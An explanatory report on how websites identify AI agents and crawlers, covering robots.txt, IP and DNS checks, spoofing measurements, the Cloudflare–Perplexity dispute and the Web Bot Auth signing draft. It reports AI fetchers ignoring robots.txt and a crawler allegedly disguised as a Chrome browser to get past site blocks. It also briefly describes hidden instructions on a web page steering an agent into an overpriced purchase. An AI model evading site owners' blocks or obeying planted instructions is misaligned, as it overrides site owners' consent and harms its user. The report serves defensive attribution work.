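# Identifying AI agents online: attached credentials and behavioural fingerprints

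## What does it take to attribute an online action to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions online on someone's behalf, such as searching for products, filling in forms, sending messages, making payments and writing code. It combines a model, usually a large language model, which picks the next step, with a harness, the software that turns the model's output into clicks, keystrokes and requests. Attribution means linking an action to the agent that took it and to the party responsible for that agent. Investigators have long attributed ordinary computer traffic, but agents make this harder because they use the same browsers, accounts and networks as people, and because a person's instruction often passes through several companies before it takes effect on a website.

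There are two main ways to find out which agent acted. The agent can carry identifying information, such as a name or a digital signature, or the website can try to recognise the agent from patterns in its traffic and behaviour.

### A flight booking

Suppose Ana asks a travel assistant to book her a direct flight to Lisbon on Friday for under 200 euros. Ana is the user, and the company that sells and runs the assistant is the operator. The operator wrote the harness but rents almost everything else. A model vendor supplies the language model. A cloud-browser company runs web browsers on its own machines and lets customers control them remotely. A proxy company forwards the browser's traffic under its own network address. The airline's web server, which receives the request, is the origin.

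The booking runs as a loop. The harness sends the model Ana's instruction and the current page, as either a screenshot or the page's underlying structure. The model returns an action, such as typing "Lisbon" in the destination box. The harness passes the action to the cloud browser as a command, the browser carries it out, and any resulting request goes through the proxy to the airline. Then the harness collects the new state of the page and the loop starts again. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes browsing agents in general this way, and notes that some run on the user's own computer, without a cloud browser.

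The airline receives a series of web requests, short messages that ask a server for a page or submit a form, but none of the exchange between harness and model. Each request has headers, which are labelled lines of extra information, and the User-Agent header gives the browser's name. The sender writes the headers, so any program can put any name there. Many browsing agents drive Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, and their User-Agent line looks like that of an ordinary person using Chrome.

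The airline also receives an IP address, the number the network uses to deliver replies. Clark and Landau explain in *Untangling Attribution* that a sender can forge the source address on a packet, the small unit in which data crosses the internet, but then the reply won't reach them. A booking requires a two-way exchange, so it needs a working address, which in Ana's case is the proxy's. The airline can look up which network that address belongs to and learn something about the proxy company, but nothing about Ana or the operator.

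The connection uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Before encryption starts, the browser sends an opening message that lists the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists, so the list is a clue to the software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that many applications can share one list, which makes the clue a loose one. A proxy that only relays the encrypted connection leaves the opening message unchanged, but one that decrypts the traffic and opens a new connection sends its own list. TLS normally lets the browser verify that it has reached the real airline, but doesn't let the airline verify anything about the browser.

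Last, the airline's pages can include a script that records what happens on them. Kang and colleagues' test site kept each visitor's IP address, request times, TLS parameters and headers, and logged clicks, typing and scrolling to the millisecond. A real airline would also have Ana's login, the name on the ticket and the payment card.

### Five meanings of "who did this?"

Now suppose the assistant buys a business-class seat for 900 euros, and Ana disputes the charge. The question "Who did this?" can mean at least five things.

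| Question | Answer in Ana's case | What the airline has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the client (the program making the request) automated? | Yes | Timing, mouse movement, browser settings |
| Which product is it? | The operator's travel assistant | A name in the headers, if the agent sends one; habits typical of that harness |
| Which model drives it? | The vendor's language model | Nothing direct |
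| Which instance acted? | The session that Ana started that morning | A login session, which another copy of the agent could share |
| On whose authority? | Ana's, for one seat under 200 euros | Her account, her name, her card |

The airline may know that a client is automated without knowing which product it is, since price scrapers and website-testing tools are automated too. Different products can also use the same model. Kang and colleagues ran three agent frameworks, AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use, on GPT-5.4-mini. One product can also use different models. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which could run on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a fault in the model may also affect other companies' assistants, while changing the model may not fix a fault in the harness.

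An instance is one running copy of an agent. Chan and colleagues define it, roughly, as one user plus one history of interaction, much like a single chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. A web page with hidden instructions could have steered Ana's session towards the expensive seat while thousands of other sessions ran normally. Common identifiers are too coarse to tell instances apart. An API token, a secret string that a program presents to use a service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only within that service. A user account doesn't distinguish between two sessions of the same user. An attacker can also copy any name that an agent puts in its requests.

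Even when an instance is correctly identified, it can be unclear on whose authority it acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes organisations that know which agent was at fault but still cannot find the accountable person. The agent may have used a shared account, it may serve many people with no record of who set which task, or nobody may have linked its identity to an owner. The paper recommends tying each agent ID to a named owner, and says that mature standards already allow this. That seems right inside one organisation, but Ana's booking involves five companies, none of which controls the others' records.

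Agents also pass work to one another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent, where the task began.

The airline can also have the reverse problem, with plenty of evidence about authority but none about the agent. If Ana gave the assistant her airline password, the airline's records would show that she bought the seat herself. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that companies may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human when customers share credentials this way.

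"Authority" is also ambiguous. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes the machine behind an attack, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a US defence computer comes from a machine in Arkansas owned by an 84-year-old woman, but the man controlling it is in Greece and has ties to a Russian crime group. An AI agent may act with nobody at the keyboard. Ana could be responsible for the 900-euro purchase if she phrased her request badly, the operator if its harness ignored the price limit, or a third party if they planted instructions on a web page. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) notes that tracing an action to a specific legal person can still identify the wrong one, since that person may be a front for somebody else.

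### Why anyone wants to know

How much attribution someone needs depends on what they will use it for. Clark and Landau give the example of an attack that floods a target with traffic. To reduce the flood, the defender needs the addresses of the attacking machines immediately and can tolerate a few mistakes. Authorities who want to prosecute the organiser can wait, but they need to identify a person.

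If a faulty assistant sends an airline thousands of fare searches, the airline wants to know what to block and, ideally, whom to contact. Identifying the specific instance is most useful here, because blocking the whole product would cut off all its other customers. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues observe that it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They compare their proposed IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

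Enforcing an access rule takes less detail, but the server needs it before it responds. An airline might welcome assistants that buy tickets and refuse scrapers that copy its fares. To do that, it must know the product, or at least its purpose, but not who Ana is. Chan and colleagues suggest a mild rule of this kind, in which services that let AI systems make payments could slow down systems without an ID but still let them in.

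Liability has the most demanding requirements for attribution. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity, such as a person or a company, and linking it to an agent or its actions. They expect it to discourage misuse, to make others more willing to deal with agents because they could obtain recourse, and to help courts apply existing law, for instance by providing evidence that an agent entered into a contract for a particular person. Ana's dispute depends on that kind of evidence. The identity need not be public. They compare it to a licence plate and suggest that only authorised parties might be able to look up the person behind an agent.

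Legal scholars disagree about whether tracing an AI's action to a human is enough. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this link "thin" identity. They contrast it with "thick" identity, which distinguishes agents as lasting units with coherent goals of their own. They think law will need both, because people cannot fully control agents that run for long periods with little supervision, so sanctions on people alone will not deter all harm. They also quote an older view from the law professor Jack Balkin, that the only question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. The disagreement is about how much control owners will have over their agents. Thin identity is enough for a disputed plane ticket, because the refund has to come from a person or a company.

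More identification is not always better. Clark and Landau rejected a proposal to attach a personal identifier to every packet. Sophisticated attackers work through other people's computers, so the identifier would often point to a victim, and everyone else would lose privacy and freedom of expression.

### Four words that are easy to confuse

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing as separate problems. Identification is saying which agent is acting, as when an assistant puts its product name in a header. Authentication is checking that claim, for example by verifying a signature. Authorisation is deciding what the agent may do, such as buy one seat for up to 200 euros. Attribution usually comes afterwards, when somebody traces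 an action back to the agent and the responsible party.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. The airline could authenticate the assistant and still not know whether Ana approved the purchase. If a password is shared, the authorisation check passes but the attribution is wrong. Booth and colleagues limit their first project to agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control over them. They leave cases like the airline's, which involve external agents from untrusted sources, for later.

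### Three kinds of evidence

An attached credential is identifying information that someone adds to an agent's actions, such as a name, a token or a signature. Credentials differ greatly in strength. A name is only a claim. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, including a thief, so Fisher and Galluzzo say that such tokens do not prove identity.

A public-key signature is stronger. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. Software combines the message with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check it. The check fails if someone alters the message, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, applies this method to web requests. With it, the airline would know that the holder of a certain key signed the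 request. It would need other grounds for believing that the key belongs to the operator, that this instance was entitled to use it, and that Ana had agreed to the purchase. Chan and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that an attacker might invent an ID and pretend that a trusted issuer created it, or might attach a genuine ID to a different instance. A signature on the ID prevents forgery but does not by itself stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance.

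A fingerprint is a pattern that helps recognise an agent whether or not it cooperates. Technical fingerprints come from the connection, headers and browser settings, and behavioural fingerprints come from timing, clicks, typing, scrolling and choices. The airline would typically feed these patterns to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and assigns each new visit to a class, such as "person" or "Ana's assistant". The result is a likelihood, so the classifier's error rates matter.

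Suppose that the assistant accounts for 100 of 1,000 visits to the airline's site. The classifier flags 120 visits, and 90 of those really are the assistant. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/120, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the assistant's visits that it caught, is 90/100, or 0.90. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

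Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare agent counts as much as a common one.

The F1 score depends on the traffic as well as the classifier. If the error rates stay the same but the assistant makes only 10 of the 1,000 visits, the classifier catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 33 others, and F1 falls to about 0.35. Test data seldom have the proportions of real traffic. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 visits from each of seven agents and 546 from people, so people made up about 7 per cent of the total. That mix is sensible for studying agents, but an airline would expect a different one. Tests can also overstate a classifier's performance if they are closed-set, meaning that every visitor belongs to a class the classifier has already learned. A public website faces the open-set problem, in which some visitors are agents that nobody has catalogued.

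The third kind of evidence is provider records, the logs that the model vendor, the operator and the other companies along the route keep for themselves. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither the affected party nor the vendor can trace an agent alone. The affected party sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, while the vendor has the account and a log of every call to its model but does not see what the agent did with the answers. The paper cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

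One proposal is to plant a marker where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a support message, and then have an authorised body ask the model's vendor to search a narrow window of its logs for that code. The method depends on the vendor's cooperation, and it fails if the operator runs the model on its own hardware, because then no vendor has a log to search. In Ana's case, the search would lead only to the travel-assistant company, which holds the vendor account, and only that company's own records can connect the session to her.

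## How do websites identify crawlers, and where does that fail for agents?

Website owners had to tell automated visitors apart long before AI agents existed, mainly because of search engines. A crawler is a program that fetches many pages automatically, for instance to build a search index. Owners usually want Google's crawler to read their pages, but not scrapers that falsely use its name. Their methods work best on a crawler that has a fixed name and runs on its operator's own machines, and whose operator wants it to be recognised. Ana's travel assistant may have no name of its own, and it runs on machines rented from other companies.

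### Names and robots.txt

The simplest method is to read the User-Agent header. Google's crawler puts "Googlebot" there. OpenAI uses "GPTBot" for the crawler that collects training data and "ChatGPT-User" for the program that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user's question calls for it. The name alone doesn't prove who sent the request. Even a company that isn't hiding may use a name that site owners cannot look up. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, CCS security conference, 2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini visited the researchers' own web server under the name "Google", which matched none of the crawler names in Google's documentation.

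Site owners use these names in robots.txt, a text file at a standard place on the site. The convention dates from 1994 and later became an internet standard, RFC 9309. Under each crawler's name, the owner lists the parts of the site that the crawler may or may not fetch. The airline might allow Googlebot everywhere and tell GPTBot to stay out of the fare pages. A cooperative crawler downloads the file, finds the rules for its name and follows them, but the file cannot stop a crawler that skips any of these steps. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people now expect to work as a licensing system.

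Robots.txt also depends on the site's owner knowing which crawlers to name. Cui and colleagues collected robots.txt files from 582,281 of the million most popular sites. Of these, 42,930 (about 7 per cent) named at least one of 18 AI crawlers. They also found 5,880 conflicts between sites' rules for AI companies' own crawlers and their rules for CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl. Many AI companies train on Common Crawl's collections, so an owner who blocks GPTBot but forgets CCBot may still be supplying training data.

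### Addresses and domain names

An IP address is harder to fake than a name, so many companies publish the address ranges their crawlers use. According to HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), OpenAI's list for ChatGPT-User included 40.84.221.224/28, the sixteen addresses from 40.84.221.224 to 40.84.221.239. ChatGPT-User visited Cui and colleagues' server in March 2025 from 40.84.221.238, which is in that range.

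The check fails if the list is out of date, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, points out that cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them. It also fails if a site checks only the autonomous system, the large network to which an address belongs, as some do. ChatGPT-User's requests come from autonomous system 8075, Microsoft's Azure cloud, where anyone can rent a machine.

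Reverse DNS lookup avoids the need for a list. DNS is the internet's directory for turning domain names into IP addresses, and a reverse lookup goes from an address to a name. Suppose the airline receives a request from 66.249.66.1 with "Googlebot" in the User-Agent header. Its server can check the visitor in three steps:

1. It looks up the name for 66.249.66.1 and gets crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
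2. It checks that the name ends in googlebot.com, a domain that Google uses for its crawler. The ending matters, because a name such as googlebot.com.example.net belongs to whoever owns example.net.
3. It looks up the address for crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com and gets 66.249.66.1, the address it started from.

The third step, forward confirmation, stops impostors. Whoever controls a block of addresses also controls its reverse records and can enter any name in them. A scraper at 203.0.113.7 could have a reverse record of crawl.googlebot.com. But only Google can create records under googlebot.com, so the forward lookup would not return 203.0.113.7, and the check would fail.

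A visitor that passes all three steps is using an address that Google lists as belonging to its crawler. Rijo reports that Google still recommends address and reverse DNS checks as the default, with signed requests as a supplement. The method doesn't work for a crawler whose operator never set up matching records, and the lookups take time, so a busy site has to store the results.

Neither check shows who told the machine to make the request. This hardly matters for a search crawler, which takes its instructions from its owner, but ChatGPT-User fetches pages for millions of people. DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, reports that attackers used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. It also reports that attackers used Meta's crawler to scan sites for weaknesses. Those requests would pass an address check because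 they came from the companies' machines.

### Directories of verified bots

Few site owners want to maintain these lists, so many rely on a directory. The best known belongs to Cloudflare, whose servers relay traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Operators apply with the information needed to recognise their bots, and site owners can then allow verified bots as a group. Rijo writes that Cloudflare added a separate category in August 2025 for signed agents, meaning automation that end users direct. There are also community lists such as Dark Visitors, but Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* that these can assign a crawler to the wrong company.

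A directory entry shows that somebody has looked into who runs a bot, but the directory's operator still needs addresses, DNS or signatures to recognise the bot's individual requests. Directories also leave out bots that never apply, so a bot's absence is no sign of bad intent. The operator's categories can also have wide effects. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, notes that one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents by default from pages with advertisements on newly added domains.

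### How often do visitors fake a crawler's name?

HUMAN Security examined two weeks of traffic from July 2025 that carried the names of 16 well-known AI crawlers. It compared each request with the network details that the crawler's company had published, and counted mismatches as fakes. By this measure, 5.7 per cent of the requests were fake. Nearly all the fakes used the name ChatGPT-User, which appeared on about 2 million fake requests a day and 10.1 million genuine ones, so roughly one in six requests under that name was fake. For Perplexity-User, which fetches pages for users of the AI search company Perplexity, the figure was one in 89.

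Almost all the fake ChatGPT-User requests came from Azure, the same network as the real ones. HUMAN believes the senders chose addresses close to OpenAI's to get past careless checks, citing 14,000 requests from 40.84.221.0, just outside the published ranges. But some requests may have come from OpenAI machines that its list did not yet include. All three of HUMAN's example addresses also end in zero, as addresses do when a logging system blanks the last part for privacy. HUMAN does not mention doing this, but if it did, some of the "fakes" were real. The suspicious traffic stayed level from day to day while the genuine traffic rose and fell with people's use of ChatGPT, which supports HUMAN's explanation.

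DataDome found much less faking in early 2026. It counted 16.4 million fake requests in the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million in the name of ChatGPT-User, and recorded 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February. Requests in PerplexityBot's name had the highest rate of faking, at nearly 2.4 per cent, so the rate for ChatGPT-User must have been lower, far below HUMAN's one in six. The two companies have different customers and measured at different times, and both sell protection against faking. A site owner can conclude that faking is routine, but shouldn't put much weight on any particular rate.

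Most sites seem not to verify the name an agent gives. DataDome's researchers sent requests under faked agent names to roughly 700,000 of the most-visited websites, and most returned the normal page. Some of those sites probably welcome every visitor and have no reason to check.

Blocking fake crawlers one IP address at a time is hard. HUMAN describes a campaign against a customer's blog that sent more than 7,000 requests a day under the names of several AI crawlers. It used over 10,000 addresses, and 61 per cent of them sent only one or two requests.

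### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Cui and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT obeys robots.txt. They set up a web server with a robots.txt file that closed one directory to ChatGPT-User, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The server's log shows that ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and then, within the same second, fetched the forbidden page. At the time, OpenAI's documentation said site owners could use robots.txt to opt out.

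Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test in May 2024 on five websites that disallowed ChatGPT-User. They asked ChatGPT 20 questions about each site's current prices or rankings, and it answered 36 to 60 per cent correctly, depending on the site. They conclude that it must have read the sites in violation of their rules. This is weaker evidence than the server log, because the answers could have come from somewhere else.

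Seiden and colleagues later showed how often that happens. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each distinct visitor its own version of the facts. One crawler might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about Alice and the others. An answer of "New York" would show that the chatbot's information had come through the first crawler. To guard against lucky guesses, they required at least two matching facts before linking a crawler to a chatbot.

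Eighteen chatbots gave usable answers. Ten returned facts that the sites had served only to a search engine's crawler, and some of those ten come from companies with no known connection to that search engine. Requests under Googlebot's name came from Google's own network, so the name was probably genuine and the chatbots were probably drawing on Google's search results. Six chatbots returned facts that the sites had served to visitors with ordinary browser names. Moonshot AI's Kimi appeared to rotate through many such names. Blocking every known AI crawler by name would therefore leave at least two routes open, through search engines and through requests under browser names. A site that closed the first would disappear from search engines.

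Seiden and colleagues then gave ten of the sites a robots.txt file that refused all crawlers, and took the other ten offline. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating facts from both groups. The content had been collected before the rules existed, so this doesn't show that any crawler broke them. Seiden and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some scrapers obeyed certain robots.txt instructions and ignored others.

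Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) made the most recent measurement, in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, between September and November 2026. They put a unique tag in every web address they gave to an AI service, so they could trace each request without relying on names or IP addresses. Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, and it had done so within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. ChatGPT-User and the fetcher of xAI, the maker of Grok, never requested the file. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the experiment cannot show what any fetcher would do when refused. But a fetcher that never reads robots.txt can follow its rules only if another of the company's programs reads the file for it.

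OpenAI has changed its position, and its documentation now says that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each request. Anthropic makes no such exception. According to Cui and colleagues, Perplexity says that Perplexity-User does not follow robots.txt. Much of the disagreement about obeying robots.txt is over whether fetching a page for a user counts as crawling.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

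This disagreement became public on 4 August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Some of Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had blocked its declared crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to refuse all bots. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers about their contents.

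Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests followed from a visitor identified as Chrome on a Mac. These came from several networks and from addresses not on Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare used network signals and machine learning to fingerprint this visitor, looked for the fingerprint across its network, and estimated that the disguised crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Cloudflare said that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped in the same test, although Cui and colleagues had seen it continue in March.

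Perplexity replied that the 3 to 6 million requests Cloudflare had attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. It said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks, making fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant that fetches a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler.

Cloudflare made two claims, and the evidence for the first is stronger. The first is that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had refused it. The test on the new domains supports this well, because almost nobody else had a reason to visit them and their contents appeared in Perplexity's answers. Perplexity's reply about BrowserBase does little to rebut it. The second claim, about the size of the operation, depends on the fingerprint belonging to Perplexity alone. If the fingerprint was that of BrowserBase's browsers, Cloudflare's count would include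 every BrowserBase customer with similar traffic. By Perplexity's figures, at least 98 per cent of the requests Cloudflare counted came from others. Neither company published the logs that would settle the number.

Kang and colleagues and *terms.txt* both cite Cloudflare's account as an established finding, which seems fair for its first claim but premature for its second. When Seiden and colleagues questioned Perplexity in the spring of 2026, its answers contained facts served to PerplexityBot and Googlebot, but none served to a visitor with an ordinary browser name. However, Perplexity could get most of that content without disguising itself, so the result is weak evidence of what it does when a site blocks it.

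### Why browsing agents are harder to identify

Cloudflare knew which company it was investigating and could ask its product questions. An airline that receives a booking from an unknown browsing agent has much less information to work with.

Websites usually can't identify an agent by its name, because agents built on Chromium look like ordinary Chrome users. Some developers choose not to announce their agents, which is the central issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

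The address may not help either. If Ana's assistant is an extension in her own browser, its requests come from her home connection, and the airline cannot block that address without blocking Ana. The assistant's operator couldn't publish a useful list of address ranges, because the list would have to include its customers' home connections. Even simple page fetchers can use addresses outside data centres, so such an address doesn't prove that a visitor is human. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher sent requests from more than a thousand networks under browser names. They checked 100 of these requests by hand, and only 38 came from hosting companies.

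If an AI assistant runs in a rented cloud browser, a reverse lookup of its IP address will at best return the cloud company's name. A price scraper and a booking assistant that rent from the same company can look identical, and a website that blocks or allows the company's address range would do the same to both.

Websites also identify crawlers by volume, because crawlers fetch thousands of pages. But an assistant booking one flight loads about as many pages as a person would. Wang and colleagues add that agents can use their models to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that many sites use to keep bots out. When they tested Cloudflare's bot detection on seven browsing agents, it detected one.

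The older checks can confirm that a visitor is a crawler whose owner wants sites to recognise it, but a visitor that fails them could be Ana, her assistant or a scraper. The main proposals for recognising assistants are signed requests, which would let them identify themselves from any address, and classifiers trained on behaviour, which would detect those that don't.

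## How do signed web requests work, and what do they prove?

Web Bot Auth lets an operator sign the web requests its agent sends, so that a website can recognise the agent on any network. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is still developing it. The latest draft, from September 2026, is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* by Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google. It applies RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web message, to bots and agents.

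Ana's travel assistant could use the method even though it runs in a rented browser behind a proxy. Its operator could keep the ordinary Chrome User-Agent line, which some pages need to display properly, and would not have to agree on a password with the airline beforehand.

### Signing and checking one request

Suppose the operator owns the domain assistant.example. It generates a private key, which stays on the machines that sign requests, and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, at a fixed path on its domain: /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. The file looks like this:

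```
{"keys": [{
  "kty": "OKP",
  "crv": "Ed25519",
  "kid": "poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x": "JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs",
  "use": "sig"
}]}
```

The long string after "x" is the public key, and the lines above it give the key's type and label. Ed25519 is a widely used signature method. The label, "kid", is a thumbprint, a short string computed from the public key, so a different key has a different label. This is a public test key from the draft, and no real operator may use it.

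At 9:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, the assistant asks the airline for Friday's fares to Lisbon. Its request carries three extra headers. (Each header would really be a single line, and the signature here is a shortened dummy.)

```
GET /fares?to=LIS&date=2026-12-04 HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (...) Chrome/...
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
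    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796115600;expires=1796115660;
    keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Wm9x...Q0g==:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| sig1 | A label that ties the three headers together, since a request can carry several signatures |
| Signature-Agent | The address where the airline can find the public key |
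| The list in brackets | The covered components, meaning the parts of the request that the signature protects: the site's name, the method (GET), the path (/fares) and the Signature-Agent entry |
| created | When the assistant signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| expires | When the signature stops being valid, here one minute later |
| keyid | The thumbprint of the key that made the signature |
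| tag | A fixed text that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature and not some other use of RFC 9421 |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The assistant doesn't sign the request as a whole. It first writes out the covered components, one per line, and then signs that text:

```
"@authority": airline.example
"@method": GET
"@path": /fares
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@method" "@path" ... tag="web-bot-auth"
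```

The last line, shortened here, repeats the contents of Signature-Input. Anyone who changed the expiry time would therefore break the signature. The airline's server checks the request as follows:

1. It reads the three headers and looks for the web-bot-auth tag.
2. It looks in its own store for a key with this keyid under assistant.example. If it has none, it can fetch the key directory. It must not follow a redirect to another address.
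3. It checks that the current time lies between the created and expires times.
4. It writes out the same lines of text from the request it received, and uses the public key to check the signature against them.

If somebody changed /fares to /refunds along the way, the airline's text would differ from the assistant's and the check would fail. The airline's server fetches the key for the first request and keeps it for later ones. A company that relays the airline's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can also check signatures for the airline.

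Meunier and Major recommend that sites classify requests as verified, invalid or unverified. A request is unverified when the site cannot tell whether it is valid, for instance because the key directory is offline. They suggest treating that result as one clue among others, since an operator's server can fail for innocent reasons.

### What the signature covers

Every signature must cover the site's name (or the full address of the page) and the Signature-Agent entry. Everything else is optional. A signature that covers only the site's name and that entry is valid for any page on the airline's site, so anyone who copied it could reuse it there until it expired. The signature in Ana's example also covers the method and path, which limits it to fare searches. But it leaves out the part of the address after the question mark, so a copied signature would also work for a search for flights to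 Oslo.

By default, the signature does not protect the body of a request, where a web form's contents go. An operator who wants to protect it must compute a digest (a short string derived from the body), put it in a header called Content-Digest, and include that header in the signature. Meunier and Major decided against requiring a digest because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body, and because it would force agents to hold back uploads they could otherwise send piece by piece.

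In Ana's dispute, the assistant probably bought the 900-euro seat by submitting a form, with the seat class and price in the body. Unless the operator chose to sign the body's digest, the signature shows only that the assistant sent something to the booking page, not what it ordered.

Operators also choose how long a signature lasts. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation suggests a minute is often enough. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison recorded the headers of a real request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Its signature covered the same four parts as Ana's and lasted an hour. It also had a nonce, a random value that lets a site detect a reused signature.

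The keyid in Willison's request matches the label of the key in OpenAI's published directory, which the bot-detection company Castle copied in *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. The directory listed that key as valid until 8 August 2025, four days after the request.

### Why the address is the identifier

Sites should not identify an agent by its key, because operators replace keys regularly and the keyid changes with the key. If the airline recorded the assistant as "the agent with key poqkLG...", it would lose track of the assistant each time the key changed. Under the September draft, the agent's identifier is instead the web address where the airline found the key.

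To change keys, the operator adds the new key to its directory before using it and leaves the old one there until it expires, so both work for a while. The operator then removes the old key, and sites stop accepting it when they next refresh their copy of the directory. In the draft's example, sites may keep a copy for a day, so a removed key could keep working for up to a day. The protocol has no faster way to cancel a key, even if it has been stolen.

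A site must also distinguish between a directory that no longer lists a key, which means the operator has withdrawn it, and one that fails to load. If the directory fails to load, the site should keep using its stored copy. Otherwise, a brief outage at assistant.example would cancel the operator's keys at every site that tried to refresh during it.

The address in the Signature-Agent header proves nothing by itself, since the sender can write any address there. Meunier and Major forbid sites from applying any policy to it until they have confirmed that the address publishes the key that signed the request. They also warn that an impostor can get through if a server looks up stored keys by keyid alone. For example, a fraudster could publish her own key at fraud.example and visit the airline's site, where the server stores the key. She could then sign a new request with that key but write assistant.example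 in the Signature-Agent header. A server that searches by keyid alone would find her key, accept the signature, and record a visit from Ana's assistant. The assistant's operator would have no way to notice, because the airline never contacted its directory, and changing its own keys would not help. The server must therefore look up the address and the key as a pair.

The fraudster could also copy the operator's public key into her own directory. She couldn't sign anything with it, but she might try to register the assistant's traffic as her own. To prevent this, an operator can use the keys in its directory to sign the directory together with its domain name. The draft recommends this, and Cloudflare's documentation requires it.

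A site can connect a key at the fixed path with the whole domain, because internet standards reserve that path for the domain's owner. The draft also lets an operator put keys at any other address, where the connection to the domain is weaker. For example, on a hosting service where each customer has a folder, a key in one customer's folder shows only that someone could write to that folder. Such an address is enough for a site to limit how many requests an agent sends, but not to match a crawler to its name in robots.txt, which requires a domain.

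### What a valid signature shows

If all the checks pass, the airline knows that someone holding a key published at assistant.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised.

| What the airline would like to know | What the signature adds |
|---|---|
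| Is the client automated? | Yes, by the sender's own account, since people's browsers don't send these signatures |
| Is it the same agent service as last week? | Yes, if the address is the same |
| Which product is it? | Only if the operator uses a separate address for each product |
| Which company runs it? | Only the domain; the company's legal name has to come from elsewhere |
| Which model, and which instance? | Nothing |
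| Did Ana approve the purchase? | Nothing |

The second row describes the protocol's main purpose. A website can search its logs for a web address that outsiders can't fake without the key, instead of an IP address or a name. The airline can then slow down, block or welcome all requests signed by assistant.example, and the decision will still apply if the operator moves to another cloud company.

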